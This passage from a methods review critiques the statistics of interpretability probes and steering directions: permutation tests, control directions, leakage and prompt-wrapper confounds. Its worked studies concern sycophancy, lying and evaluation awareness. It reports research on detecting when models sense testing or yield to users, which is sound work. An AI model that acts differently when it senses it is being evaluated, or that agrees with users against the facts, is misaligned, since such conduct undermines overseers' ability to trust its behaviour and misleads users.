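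When labels come in clusters, free shuffling has the opposite fault. If there are ten topics with 20 statements each, and all the statements on a topic have the same label, free shuffling treats these as 200 separate labels, although only ten were assigned. It mixes positive and negative labels within each topic, so the differences between topics mostly cancel in the shuffled data but not in the real data. The test would then reject far too often. Shuffling the labels of whole topics avoids this.

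Studies of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between token positions, face a similar problem. Heads in the same layer read the same inputs, so they are not independent. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) therefore compares two types of head by shuffling the type labels within each layer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) does the same to test whether the heads most important for sycophancy are also those most important for lying. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 208 heads, the top 15 heads for each behavior had 13 in common, compared with about one expected by chance. Shuffling across layers would exaggerate the significance of this overlap if important heads of both kinds tend to occur in the same layers. The overlap remained significant in all eight models under the within-layer shuffle.

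*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looks for a direction that separates conversations in which a model gave in to a user's pushback from those in which it held firm. Its permutation test shuffles these labels only among conversations about the same question. The model may give in more readily on some questions than on others, and activations also differ between questions. Shuffling within each question preserves its mix of outcomes, so differences between questions cannot give the real labels an advantage over the shuffled ones.

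All these schemes assume exchangeability, meaning that if the label did not matter, every permitted relabelling would be equally likely. For sign flips, *SteerCheck* (2026) states that without the intended association, either member of each pair could equally well have been the positive one. This assumption is about how the data arose, and the activations cannot confirm it. *SteerCheck* also measures alignment leakage, the similarity to the real direction that its scrambled directions retain, but notes that this cannot confirm the assumption either. If positive prompts always have extra wording, the assumption fails and the test can reject the null hypothesis because of the wording.

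Aamir and Bin Adil also matched conversations by question, but they had only one conversation for each combination of question and type of pressure. Two conversations about the same question with opposite outcomes therefore always differ in the type of pressure, so shuffling within questions cannot separate the effect of giving in from the effect of the pressure on the activations. Shuffling within types of pressure would control for pressure but not for the question. No shuffle can control for both, because each combination contains only one conversation.

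They also estimated a separate direction within each of the four pressure types, without matching questions. They reasoned that if their main direction mostly detected pressure type, these four directions should be close to perpendicular. This analysis provides useful supporting evidence, but it has its own confound.

### Refitting the direction or relabelling the scores

A permutation test should refit the direction after each shuffle of the labels, even when each fit is slow. Estimating the direction once, scoring every example along it, and then shuffling the labels on those scores favors the real labels, because the direction was fitted to them.

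Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, ran both versions of the test. They prompted language models to play 75 social roles at five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to national and global figures such as the president of the World Bank. Their axis is the average activation for levels 4 and 5 minus the average for levels 1 and 2. In both of their 8-billion-parameter models, the roles' positions along the axis had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with their levels.

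The fixed-axis test keeps every role's position and shuffles the levels 20,000 times. The rebuilt-axis test builds a new axis from the shuffled levels each time. The table gives the p-values for Qwen3-8B, then Llama-3.1-8B.

| Statistic | Axis rebuilt | Axis fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with level | 0.131, 0.071 | 1/20,001 in both |
| Level 3 falls between the ends | 0.020, 0.005 | 1/20,001 in both |
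| Gap between levels 4 and 5 | 0.320, 0.318 | 0.418, 0.415 |
| Cosine with the main axis of variation | 0.001, 0.001 | does not apply |

No shuffle of the levels matched the real rank correlation when the axis was kept fixed, but 13% of shuffles in Qwen and 7% in Llama matched it when the axis was rebuilt from the shuffled levels. A rebuilt axis is fitted to separate its own two end groups, which contain 60 of the 75 roles, so a high rank correlation is much less surprising than the fixed-axis test implies.

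Level 3's position between the two ends passed both versions of the test, and this result is less circular because level 3 is not used to build the axis. The real axis also lies unusually close to the direction along which the roles vary most. The order of levels 4 and 5 failed both versions. Qin and colleagues report all of this and do not claim the full five-level order as independent evidence. The better-supported finding is that these models' activations vary across roles mainly along the difference between small-scale and large-scale roles.

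A permutation test can keep the direction fixed if the direction comes from other data. In a further experiment, Qin and colleagues built the axis from seven domains, such as housing and education, and used it to score an eighth. The eighth domain's labels had no influence on the axis, so shuffling them would be a fair test. The average rank correlation in the held-out domains ranged from 0.887 to 1.000, depending on the model and on where in the input they read the activations.

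Held-out scoring also guards against comparing a score from the fitting data with 0.5, which is a mistake because fitting inflates the score. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, the capitulation direction in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* had an AUROC of 0.708 on the conversations used to fit it and 0.548 on questions left out of the fit. Directions fitted to scrambled labels and scored on held-out questions averaged 0.487, with a standard deviation of 0.047, so the held-out result is unremarkable. A test on the fitting data would also be valid if the scrambled directions were scored on their own fitting data, because their scores would be inflated too.

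### The smallest attainable p-value

The p-value from a permutation test cannot fall below one divided by the number of distinct labellings, however many shuffles are run. This limit applied when Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared seven steering directions in *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. Two of the directions change how much risk a model takes in a task, and five change how it describes its own attitude to risk. They tested whether directions of the same kind are more similar to each other than to directions of the other kind. Seven directions can be split into groups of two and five in only 21 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

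All four of their models had that minimum p-value, so the real split was the most clearly separated of the 21. A second test split four directions into two pairs, which gave three possible partitions and a minimum p-value of 1/3. Kocielnik and colleagues say readers should not take these p-values as evidence, and they rely on the effect size instead. The mean absolute cosine was 0.35 to 0.53 higher within the two kinds than between them, depending on the model.

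Agreement among four models does not make up for the small number of labellings, because the same seven recipes produced the directions in every model. Relabelling a recipe relabels its direction in all four models at once, so there are still 21 possible labellings.

The smallest possible p-value depends on the number of independently labelled units, so the limit also affects small sets of pairs. N pairs allow 2^N patterns of sign flips, but flipping every sign reverses the direction without changing its length, so half the patterns are duplicates. Five pairs give a minimum p-value of 1/16, which is above 0.05, and six give 1/32. With 20 pairs the minimum is about two in a million. In the example with ten topics, five of them positive, there are 252 ways to assign the labels and 126 distinct lengths, even though the dataset contains 200 statements.

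### Searching over layers and heads

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer to use, so they try many and report the best. In a model with 28 layers, testing every layer at the 0.05 level would give at least one false positive 76% of the time if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 28 layers, 0.05 becomes about 0.0018, and each test needs at least 559 shuffles to reach it. Pfau and colleagues point out that the number of shuffles must grow in proportion to the number of layers, so the total computation can grow with the square of the number of layers. *Refit the Probe* uses the Holm procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With eight tests and a minimum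 of 1/501, its smallest possible corrected value is about 0.016. The study reports that all its corrected values are at or below 0.02, which is close to the lowest that its 500 draws allow.

These corrections can be too strict because they ignore the similarity between layers. A maximum statistic accounts for that similarity. For each scrambling, researchers apply the same scrambled labels at every layer, compute the statistic at each one, and keep only the largest value. They then compare the real maximum with this distribution of maxima. The correction is slight when all the layers behave almost identically, and close to Bonferroni's when they behave independently. The statistic has to be comparable across layers. AUROC roughly is, but the length of a mean difference depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers should first standardise it against each layer's own null distribution.

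*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how much searching for the best result can affect a p-value. It tested four attention heads that ablation had singled out among 192 heads in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. All four were among the 38 heads with the highest scores for copying text, and shuffling the scores across the heads gave a p-value of 0.0013. The study then allowed for the possibility that someone had tried three kinds of score and three cut-offs and kept the best result. Including the same search in every shuffle raised the p-value to 0.0133, which is about ten times larger but still below the usual 0.05 threshold.

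A borderline result may no longer be significant once the test accounts for choosing the best of many layers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* found a best AUROC of 0.582, just above its permutation threshold of 0.574. The permutation AUROCs used to set that threshold averaged 0.504, about what one would expect from a single layer. The best of many layers would average more, so taking the maximum across layers in each permutation would probably have raised the threshold above 0.582. The study still rejected the direction because it had also required a much higher AUROC.

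### What a rejection establishes

A small p-value is evidence that the labels and activations in this dataset are associated more strongly than they would be under the chosen scrambling. The association may come from the concept or from anything else that differs consistently with the label. It may also be weak, because any consistent difference will pass the test with enough data, as with split-half stability. If the mean difference in the running example were a tenth as long, reaching the same ten standard deviations would take about 1,300 pairs instead of 20.

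A large p-value is similarly hard to interpret without knowing how large an effect the test could have detected. Aamir and Bin Adil compare each AUROC with a permutation threshold but give no confidence intervals for the AUROCs. They describe their smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, as underpowered, so they do not conclude that it lacks a capitulation direction.

When the statistic is the length of the mean difference or the AUROC, the result of the permutation test cannot depend on whether the model uses the direction. If all the layers after the one under study were replaced with layers that ignored the direction, the stored activations would be identical, and so would every scrambled estimate and the p-value.

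## How activation geometry changes what a null tests

Researchers also estimate a control direction from pairs with scrambled labels, steer the model with it, and compare its effect with that of the real direction. This comparison uses the model's output, so it can provide evidence about causal effect that a test on stored activations cannot. But the geometry of the activations affects how hard the test is to pass. If the control direction points almost the same way as the real one, the two will have similar effects even if the real direction works as intended.

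### Effective dimension

Activations usually vary much more along some directions than along others. Principal component analysis finds these directions. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. If the variances along the components are λ₁, λ₂, …, the participation ratio gives the approximate number of directions that the variance occupies:

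PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio equals the number of dimensions if they all have the same variance, and 1 if all the variance lies along one direction. If the noise variance of 25 in the running example is spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the ratio is 100. If 16 of the 25 units lie along one direction and the other 9 are spread evenly over the remaining 99, the ratio is 2.4.

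Real activations can be even more concentrated. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured the ratio in six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It was 1.4 at the final layer of the smallest GPT-2, whose activations have 768 entries, but 113 at the final layer of a small Pythia model with 512 entries. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it was 19 at the final layer and 1.02 at a middle layer, where one direction held 99% of the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) links this kind of concentration to a few entries with very large values, which reached about 8,000 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

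The participation ratio (PR) also indicates how similar unrelated directions tend to be. The cosine between two independent random vectors with this covariance has a standard deviation of about 1/√PR when PR is large. If variance is even across all d dimensions, this becomes 1/√d, the value for uniformly random directions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream at different tokens in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 that even variance would give. The study used the measured figure to decide which cosines were too large to be chance. A split-half cosine also needs a measured baseline, because 1/√d can understate the spread expected by chance.

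Older work uses "anisotropy" in a slightly different sense. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) defined it as the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen words, which can be high because all the activations share a large common component. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few dimensions dominate these cosines. Subtracting one member of a contrastive pair from the other removes what all activations share, so the common component is largely absent from a difference of means, but the concentration of variance still affects it.

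### Three kinds of control direction

*SteerCheck* compares a steering direction with three families of controls, which preserve progressively more of how researchers obtained the real one.

To make an isotropic random direction, researchers draw every entry independently from the same normal distribution. The result matches the real direction only in length or strength, and in a high-dimensional space the two are nearly perpendicular. Beating these controls shows that the real direction has more effect than an arbitrary disturbance of the same size.

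The next family consists of random directions within the top principal components of the activations. The model's activations normally vary along these directions, so this family helps rule out the possibility that any such direction would have worked. But it may miss the directions to which the output is most sensitive. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) compared the 15 directions of highest variance with the 15 along which the output changes most sharply, at one layer of a Qwen model. The average cosine between the two subspaces was 0.077, about what two random subspaces would give.

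For the third family, researchers average the pair differences with random signs, as in a permutation test, and rescale the result to match the strength of the real intervention. These sign-scrambled directions come from the same prompts, activations and calculation as the real direction, and lack only its consistent labels. They can still retain much of the real direction, even though they look like the fairest controls.

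### Alignment leakage

*SteerCheck* gives a formula for how much they retain. Let u be the observed mean difference scaled to length one, and let each ε_i be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The scrambled average is

s = (ε_1 d_1 + ε_2 d_2 + … + ε_N d_N) / N

Its component along u is the average of the terms ε_i (d_i·u). These have random signs, so the component averages zero over many scramblings and has a standard deviation of rms(d_i·u)/√N, where rms is the square root of the mean square. The length of s is about rms(‖d_i‖)/√N, because the products between different pairs cancel on average. Dividing the component by the length gives the cosine, and √N drops out:

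sd(cos(s, u)) ≈ A = rms(d_i·u) / rms(‖d_i‖)

A² is the share of the pair differences' total squared length that lies along the observed direction, u. Adding pairs shortens the scrambled average by the same proportion along u as in every other direction, so more data does not make scrambled directions more nearly perpendicular to u.

Suppose the running example has enough pairs for u to lie close to the true mean direction, and that the noise is spread evenly over 100 dimensions. The pair differences then have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25 along u, so A = √(1.25/26) ≈ 0.22. An isotropic direction in 100 dimensions would have a spread of 0.10. If 16 of the 25 units of noise lie along u, A rises to √(17/26) ≈ 0.81.

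The formula overstates the leakage in the second case. It treats the length of s as nearly constant, but when so much of the variance lies along u, the scramblings with a large component along u are also the longest. The actual standard deviation would be about 0.67 if the rest of the noise occupied many dimensions. *SteerCheck* found a similar pattern when it simulated 4,000 scramblings for each of 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer. On a dataset about complying with harmless requests, A ranged from 0.78 to 0.97 across layers, and the simulated spread ranged from 0.64 to 0.87. Across all 21 combinations, the two had a correlation of 0.98 and an average error of 0.075. The spread was never below 0.44, though all the models came from two related Qwen series.

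A high A can come from consistent pairs as well as from noise along u. In the extreme case, where every pair has exactly the same difference, each scrambled average is a positive or negative multiple of the real direction. After rescaling, about half the controls are identical to the real intervention and the other half are its reverse. The p-value is then about one half, so this comparison cannot detect the direction even though the pairs are perfectly consistent.

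The permutation test on the length of the mean difference avoids this problem because it does not rescale the scrambled averages. With 200 identical pairs, those averages would typically be only 7% as long as the real one. Anisotropy can still weaken the test. With 20 pairs and noise spread over 768 dimensions, the real squared length was about ten standard deviations above the scrambled values. If 16 of the 25 units of noise lay along the mean direction instead, with the size of the mean difference and the total noise per pair unchanged, about 15% of scramblings would reach the real data's expected squared length of 2.25.

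### Matching the dose

To compare the effects of two directions, researchers first have to decide how strongly to apply each. They usually add vectors of equal length, but these can disturb the model by very different amounts.

Quemy added vectors of equal length to the final-layer activations of the smallest GPT-2. He measured the disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

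KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

Here p(t) and q(t) are the original and altered probabilities of token t. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change. It averaged 0.56 for random directions, 0.12 for the eight directions of highest variance, and 6.0 for eight directions chosen because the output is sensitive to them. In this layer, a control vector from the top principal components would have changed the output much less than an isotropic one of the same length.

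The order varies by layer. When Lee and Heimersheim (2024) perturbed layer 6 of the same model in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, random directions that followed the covariance of real activations changed the output more than isotropic ones did. Variance therefore does not reliably predict which of two vectors will change the output more.

*SteerCheck* therefore matches directions by their effect on unrelated prompts. For each direction, it adjusts the strength until the average KL divergence over 16 generated tokens is between 0.09 and 0.11. The calculation uses only neutral prompts, so a direction cannot gain an advantage by having its strength tuned on the target behaviour. This average is called the off-target KL divergence, written κ. For a small intervention cv, where c is the strength,

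κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a small movement in each direction. A behaviour score s changes by about c(v·g), where g is its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Solving the first equation for c gives

change in s ≈ √(2κ) × (v·g) / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, the test measures how much the direction changes the behaviour for a given amount of general disturbance. This is closer to what people mean by a specific effect than the change per unit of length is. But the match holds only for the chosen neutral prompts and number of tokens, so two directions that match there may disturb other text differently.

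### The SteerCheck audit

The main experiment, at layer 28 of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Steering with this direction raised the difference between the model's raw scores for the two possible answers by an average of 4.23 across 128 test questions. *SteerCheck* then steered with 320 directions from each control family at matched KL divergence.

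| Control family | Standard deviation of cosine with real direction | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that matched the real effect | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Top eight components | 0.338 | 8% | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Sign-scrambled | 0.577 | 25% | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 |

The significance threshold was set in advance at 0.01, so the average effect was significant against the first two families but not the third. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, it would have been significant against all three. The four scrambled directions that matched the real effect had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the real direction, so they were hardly independent of it.

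The cosines for the second family also indicate how much of the real direction lies within the top eight components. The cosines between random directions in an eight-dimensional subspace and any fixed direction inside it have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.354. The measured standard deviation was 0.338, which implies that about nine tenths of the real direction's squared length lay within the top eight components. Controls drawn from these components are therefore partly aligned with the real direction they are meant to test.

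For the sign-scrambled family, A was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. *SteerCheck* stresses that this leakage does not invalidate the permutation test. If the scrambling satisfies exchangeability, the false positive rate stays within its limit however similar the controls are to the real direction. Leakage does reduce the test's ability to detect a real effect, so failure against scrambled controls is weak evidence that a direction is not specific. Anyone reporting such a test should also report A and the distribution of cosines, which can both be computed from the stored activations alone.

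The audit also required the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, roughly the fifth percentile, to exceed the corresponding value for the controls. The direction failed this stricter requirement against all three families. Its seventh-smallest effect was −1.5, so steering moved at least seven answers the wrong way. *SteerCheck* did not establish how often this part of the test would detect a specific direction, so it treats the result as a failure to show specificity, not as evidence that there is none.

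Each of the 960 controls has a known cosine with the real direction and a measured effect. The table groups them by cosine to show how the effect changes with alignment.

| Average cosine | Number of directions | Effect, as a share of the real direction's |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 85% |
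| 0.69 | 55 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 97% |

Directions perpendicular to the real one still had 29% of its effect, so a large part of steering's effect on this score came from disturbing the model in almost any way. Directions with a cosine near 0.30 had 73%, and moving the rest of the way to the real direction added only 27 percentage points. Within the sign-scrambled family, cosine and effect had a rank correlation of 0.94. The direction does matter, since its exact reverse lowered the score by 3.90. But a large effect does not single out this direction, because many substantially different directions have nearly as large an effect.

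These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and *SteerCheck* calculated them after its main results were known. The table also pools families that differ in more than alignment, so it does not isolate the effect of alignment.

A second experiment suggests that the effect levels off as a direction's cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score increases. *SteerCheck* built artificial directions with chosen cosines to that gradient. Raising the cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, increased the effect only from 1.70 to 4.27. The real direction had a cosine of 0.15, and the results for the artificial directions predict an effect of about 3.95 at that value. At this dose, a direction apparently needs only a modest component along the gradient to produce most of the available effect.

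Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found something similar when they split a steering vector into two parts. One part lay in a small subspace that affects the model's choice between answer letters. It held 15.4% of the vector's squared length (a cosine of about 0.39 with the whole vector) but kept 96.3% of the effect they were studying. A scrambled direction that happened to retain this part would be a very strong control, regardless of the rest.

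### Transfer to new questions

*SteerCheck* also tested whether the anti-sycophancy effect holds on other data, which comparisons with control directions cannot show. On 1,024 new fact-checking items, the intervention raised the score by 0.37 in Qwen3. It did not work in DeepSeek-V2-Lite or the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and it lowered the score in Gemma. The share of correct choices did not improve reliably in any of the three models.

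In another test, *SteerCheck* presented each of 64 facts twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right. A direction that makes a model more truthful should help in the first case without hurting in the second. The test used two scoring methods in each of two models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Steering raised the score with mistaken users in all four combinations, but it lowered the score with correct users in three, where the direction may simply have made the model disagree more. In the fourth, Qwen3 with complete answer choices, steering did not lower the score with correct users. The corrected p-values for this combination were 0.009 against isotropic controls, 0.050 against controls from the top components, and 0.081 against scrambled controls, so the evidence weakened as the controls became more aligned with the direction.

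When the models wrote their own answers and three people rated them, the ranking of the models reversed. In DeepSeek, the share of answers giving the correct fact to a mistaken user rose by 17 percentage points, with no detectable harm when the user was right. In Qwen3, which had the strongest forced-choice results, the share rose by less than 2 points, well within the uncertainty. The forced-choice score is therefore a doubtful measure of whether a model corrects mistaken users in free text.

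### Shuffled controls that average zero

*How Far Can You Steer?* appears to contradict the finding that scrambled directions are strong controls. Across 109 steering interventions on seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, its shuffled-label controls had average gains between −0.011 and 0.009, depending on the model, compared with 0.124 for the real directions.

Scrambled controls can average near zero even when leakage is severe. Flipping every sign in a scrambling reverses the resulting direction, and both versions are equally likely. If reversing a direction roughly reverses its effect, the controls will average close to zero however closely they align with the real direction. In the extreme case of identical pairs, half the controls would match the real direction's gain of 0.124 and half would lose the same amount, so their average would be zero.

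It is more informative to compare the real direction with the upper end of the control distribution. For every intervention, the study drew 20 controls of each kind and checked whether the real direction beat their 97.5th percentile. The real direction did so in 96% of interventions with isotropic controls of equal length, 84% with random controls at equal KL divergence, and 72.5% with shuffled labels. In Llama 3.1, the figures were 91% with isotropic controls and 53% with shuffled labels. Shuffled directions were therefore considerably harder to beat than random ones of the same length, as expected if they retained part of the real direction. With 20 draws, the 97.5th percentile is a rough estimate, and the paper presents these percentages as descriptive.

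The remaining difference between the two studies could have several causes. *How Far Can You Steer?* gave its shuffled directions the same length as the real ones, and used KL matching only for random directions. If shuffled directions disturb the output less than real ones at the same length, they were tested with a weaker intervention. The behaviours, layers and strengths also differed, and *How Far Can You Steer?* limited how much its strengths could reduce the model's performance on other tasks.

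The answer format may also matter. In the pairs that *SteerCheck* used to build its direction, the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". The difference between these words therefore had the same sign in every pair, which would raise A, and it could also have become part of the direction. Gao and colleagues showed that this can happen with answer letters in directions for judging behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. When they reassigned the letters, steering moved the models more towards the letter that had originally marked the target answer than towards the target answer itself, under all five new assignments.

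*How Far Can You Steer?* scores the intended answer regardless of which letter marks it. If the letters vary across its training pairs, the sign of the difference between them is random from pair to pair. That difference would then contribute little to the real direction but substantially to the scrambled ones, making the scrambled directions less aligned with the real one and weaker as controls. This is speculative, but computing A for each of the 109 interventions would show whether leakage was lower there.

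### Balanced scrambling

Yang, Hannig and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in gene-expression data from cancer patients (*Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations*). They measured the difference between two groups by how many standard deviations the real mean difference lay above the permuted ones. When they moved two groups steadily further apart in simulations with 100 dimensions, this measure rose at first, as it should, but then fell.

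The cause is that a random permutation rarely mixes the groups evenly. If r members of each group change places between groups of size m and n, the expected mean difference after permutation is the real one multiplied by

ξ = 1 − r/m − r/n

With 100 members in each group and 40 exchanges, ξ is 0.2, so a fifth of the real difference remains. Once the groups are far enough apart, this remainder outweighs the noise. Yang and colleagues looked at the permutation with the largest mean difference for three increasing distances between the groups. Its direction was 56°, 33° and 8° from the real one (cosines of 0.56, 0.84 and 0.99), so at the largest distance the permuted labels gave nearly the original direction.

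For contrastive pairs, the corresponding factor is the number of unflipped pairs minus the number of flipped pairs, divided by N. With 200 pairs, its magnitude is typically about 0.07. In the running example, the remainder of the real difference therefore has a length of about 0.07, while the averaged noise has a length of about 0.35. Both lengths shrink as 1/√N, so their ratio stays at about 0.2.

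Yang and colleagues recommend using only balanced permutations, for which ξ is close to zero. For paired data, this means flipping exactly half the pairs. In their simulations, the measure kept rising as the groups moved apart when they used balanced permutations. Balanced permutations also corrected an odd result in the cancer data, where the ordinary method had rated leukaemia and bladder cancer as less distinct than bladder and breast cancer.

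Balancing can make p-values inaccurate. Koning and Hemerik (2022), in *More Efficient Exact Group-Invariance Testing*, explain that a permutation test is exact when the permitted scramblings form a group, meaning that applying any two in succession gives another permitted one. Balanced scramblings usually do not form a group, because two patterns that each flip half the pairs may differ on only two pairs, and applying both then flips only those two. Without a group, the test may reject too often or too rarely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that balanced permutations can make p-values too small, but they use their measure to compare strengths of evidence and correct it for a related bias, which is negligible except in very small samples.

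Koning and Hemerik solve this by choosing a smaller set of balanced patterns that does form a group. They prove that the test remains exact with this smaller set, and that removing the leftover signal lets it detect weaker effects. For N pairs, such a set can contain at most N patterns, including the one that flips nothing. With 128 pairs, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/128, or about 0.008.

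Balancing also removes only the leakage from the mean difference, not the leakage from noise along u. In the running example with noise spread over 100 dimensions, A falls from 0.22 to √(0.25/25), or 0.10, the same as for an isotropic direction. With 16 of the 25 units of noise along u, it falls only from 0.81 to 0.80. If the standard deviation of d_i·u is nearly equal to its rms, balancing will hardly help.

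*SteerCheck* ran a later experiment to show that a direction could pass its full set of tests. It used balanced controls, which flipped the signs of exactly eight pairs in every block of 16. A direction for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen3 and DeepSeek, and one for reducing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen3. None of these three results still passed in a sensitivity analysis that allowed for a slight departure from exchangeability. *SteerCheck* had tested the original anti-sycophancy direction against controls with independent random signs, which can retain part of the mean difference. The later passes therefore do not show that a good direction could have beaten those controls.

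## How prompt structure produces stable directions

Researchers often build contrastive pairs from templates. To find a direction for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it, they might place a paragraph announcing a test before each of 200 tasks, and a paragraph describing ordinary use before the same tasks. A prompt wrapper is the fixed text and layout around a prompt's varying content. The two wrappers here differ in the concept, but also in length, vocabulary and tone. Those differences are the same in all 200 pairs, so averaging over the pairs does not remove them.

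### Concept part and wrapper part

So far, μ has stood for the whole average difference between positive and negative examples, whatever its cause. Now let μ be only the part due to the concept, and let τ be the part due to everything else that differs between the two wrappers:

d_i = μ + τ + e_i

The noise e_i varies from pair to pair, but μ and τ do not. When researchers split the pairs at random, both halves contain the same τ, and the expected split-half cosine becomes

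cos(a, b) ≈ ‖μ + τ‖² / (‖μ + τ‖² + tr(Σ)/m)

Suppose the wrappers don't convey the concept, so that μ = 0. The cosine still tends to 1 as the number of pairs grows. If τ has length 1 and the noise variance is 25 per pair, as in the running example, the cosine is 0.80 with 200 pairs and 0.98 with 2,000, the same as for a real concept of the same strength.

If every positive prompt uses one wrapper and every negative prompt uses the other, permuting the labels cannot separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the wrapper. Swapping the labels within a pair reverses both μ and τ, so a wrapper difference of length 1 exceeds the result for permuted labels by as much as a concept difference of length 1 would. Changing the test statistic does not help, because the labels and the wrappers divide the prompts into the same two groups.

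A second pair of wrappers for the same concept does give new information. Its direction is μ + τ′, with a different wrapper part. Suppose that μ, τ and τ′ are all perpendicular, that τ and τ′ are equally long, and that there are enough pairs to make the noise negligible. The dot product of the two directions is then ‖μ‖², because the other terms vanish, and each direction has squared length ‖μ‖² + ‖τ‖². So

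cos(μ + τ, μ + τ′) = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖τ‖²)

The cosine is zero when there is no concept part, and 0.37 when ‖τ‖² = 1.7‖μ‖². Adding more pairs with the same wrappers will not raise it. However, under the formula, anything the wrappers share counts as part of the concept. If both test announcements are longer than the texts they are paired with, τ·τ′ will probably be positive, making the cosine higher than the concept alone would.

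### Thirty-six wrappers for one concept

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured both kinds of cosine for evaluation awareness. The study uses six framings that announce an evaluation, such as a supervised trial or a benchmark, and six that describe ordinary deployment, such as a private chat. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gives 36 wrapper pairs, all placed around identical task text. For each pair, Noël computed a difference of means in ten open models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, using activations averaged over nearly all the tokens in the prompt. A long wrapper could dominate this average by supplying most of the tokens, so Noël repeated the comparison with the last token alone.

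| Directions compared | Average over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrapper pair, separate halves of the tasks | 0.9995 | 0.9835 |
| Different wrapper pairs | 0.3749 | 0.3520 |

A researcher with one wrapper pair would have seen only the first row and concluded that the direction was almost perfectly stable.

Under the simple formula, a cosine of 0.3749 means that the wrapper part has about 1.7 times the squared length of the concept part. In Noël's crossed design, 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all wrapper pairs, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. The common share is below 0.3749 because some wrapper pairs have a framing in common. Each pair has the same evaluation framing as five of the other 35 and the same deployment framing as another five. The shares imply cosines of about 0.67 when the evaluation framing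 is the same, 0.59 when the deployment framing is the same and 0.27 for the remaining 25 pairs, which average 0.375 across all 35. Two researchers who wrote all their framings independently should therefore expect a cosine nearer 0.27 than 0.37.

The common 27% may reflect something besides the concept. Noël prints three of the deployment framings in full, and all three deny that anyone is grading or reviewing the exchange. If the other three do the same, the common part will include the model's response to those denials. Some of the variation between framings may also be variation in the concept itself, since a red-team exercise and a leaderboard run are different kinds of test.

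The near-perfect split-half cosine is due in large part to how Noël built the prompts. The task text is the same on both sides of each pair, so most of it cancels and leaves the wrappers. A direction estimated from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. By the formula for sampling noise, this implies a noise variance of about 1.5% of the squared length of the mean difference, compared with 25 times that squared length in the running example. Archit Manek's contrastive sets for the same concept, released in 2026, vary in surface form from item to item. In those sets, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.138, although the split-half cosine was 0.931. A high split-half cosine can therefore come from repeating one fixed contrast many times or from averaging many varied ones.

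The choice of wrapper also affected whether scores appeared to rise with model size. Researchers in this area score each model by how far its AUROC departs from 0.5 at the best layer. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size was positive for 21 wrapper pairs and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for a given wrapper pair was fairly repeatable. When Noël computed the slopes on separate halves of the scoring items, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78. Two published studies, one of them Manek's, had reported trends of opposite sign, and both of their correlations fall within the range found across the 36 wrapper pairs.

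Even the result of a permutation test can depend on the prompt layout. Noël flipped signs at random within Manek's pairs and scored the resulting directions the same way as the real one. Manek's released code contains two prompt layouts and does not record which one produced the published scores. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the published score of 0.211 was 2.07 standard deviations above the average for the sign-flipped directions under the first layout and 0.18 above it under the second. Of four models, one exceeded two standard deviations under the first layout and two others did under the second.

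The scrambled directions scored well partly because the scoring set is easy to separate. Its "testing" items are multiple-choice questions and its "deployment" items are real user requests. A classifier based only on which words occurred reached an AUROC of 0.993. Many directions that respond to format would separate such a set to some extent.

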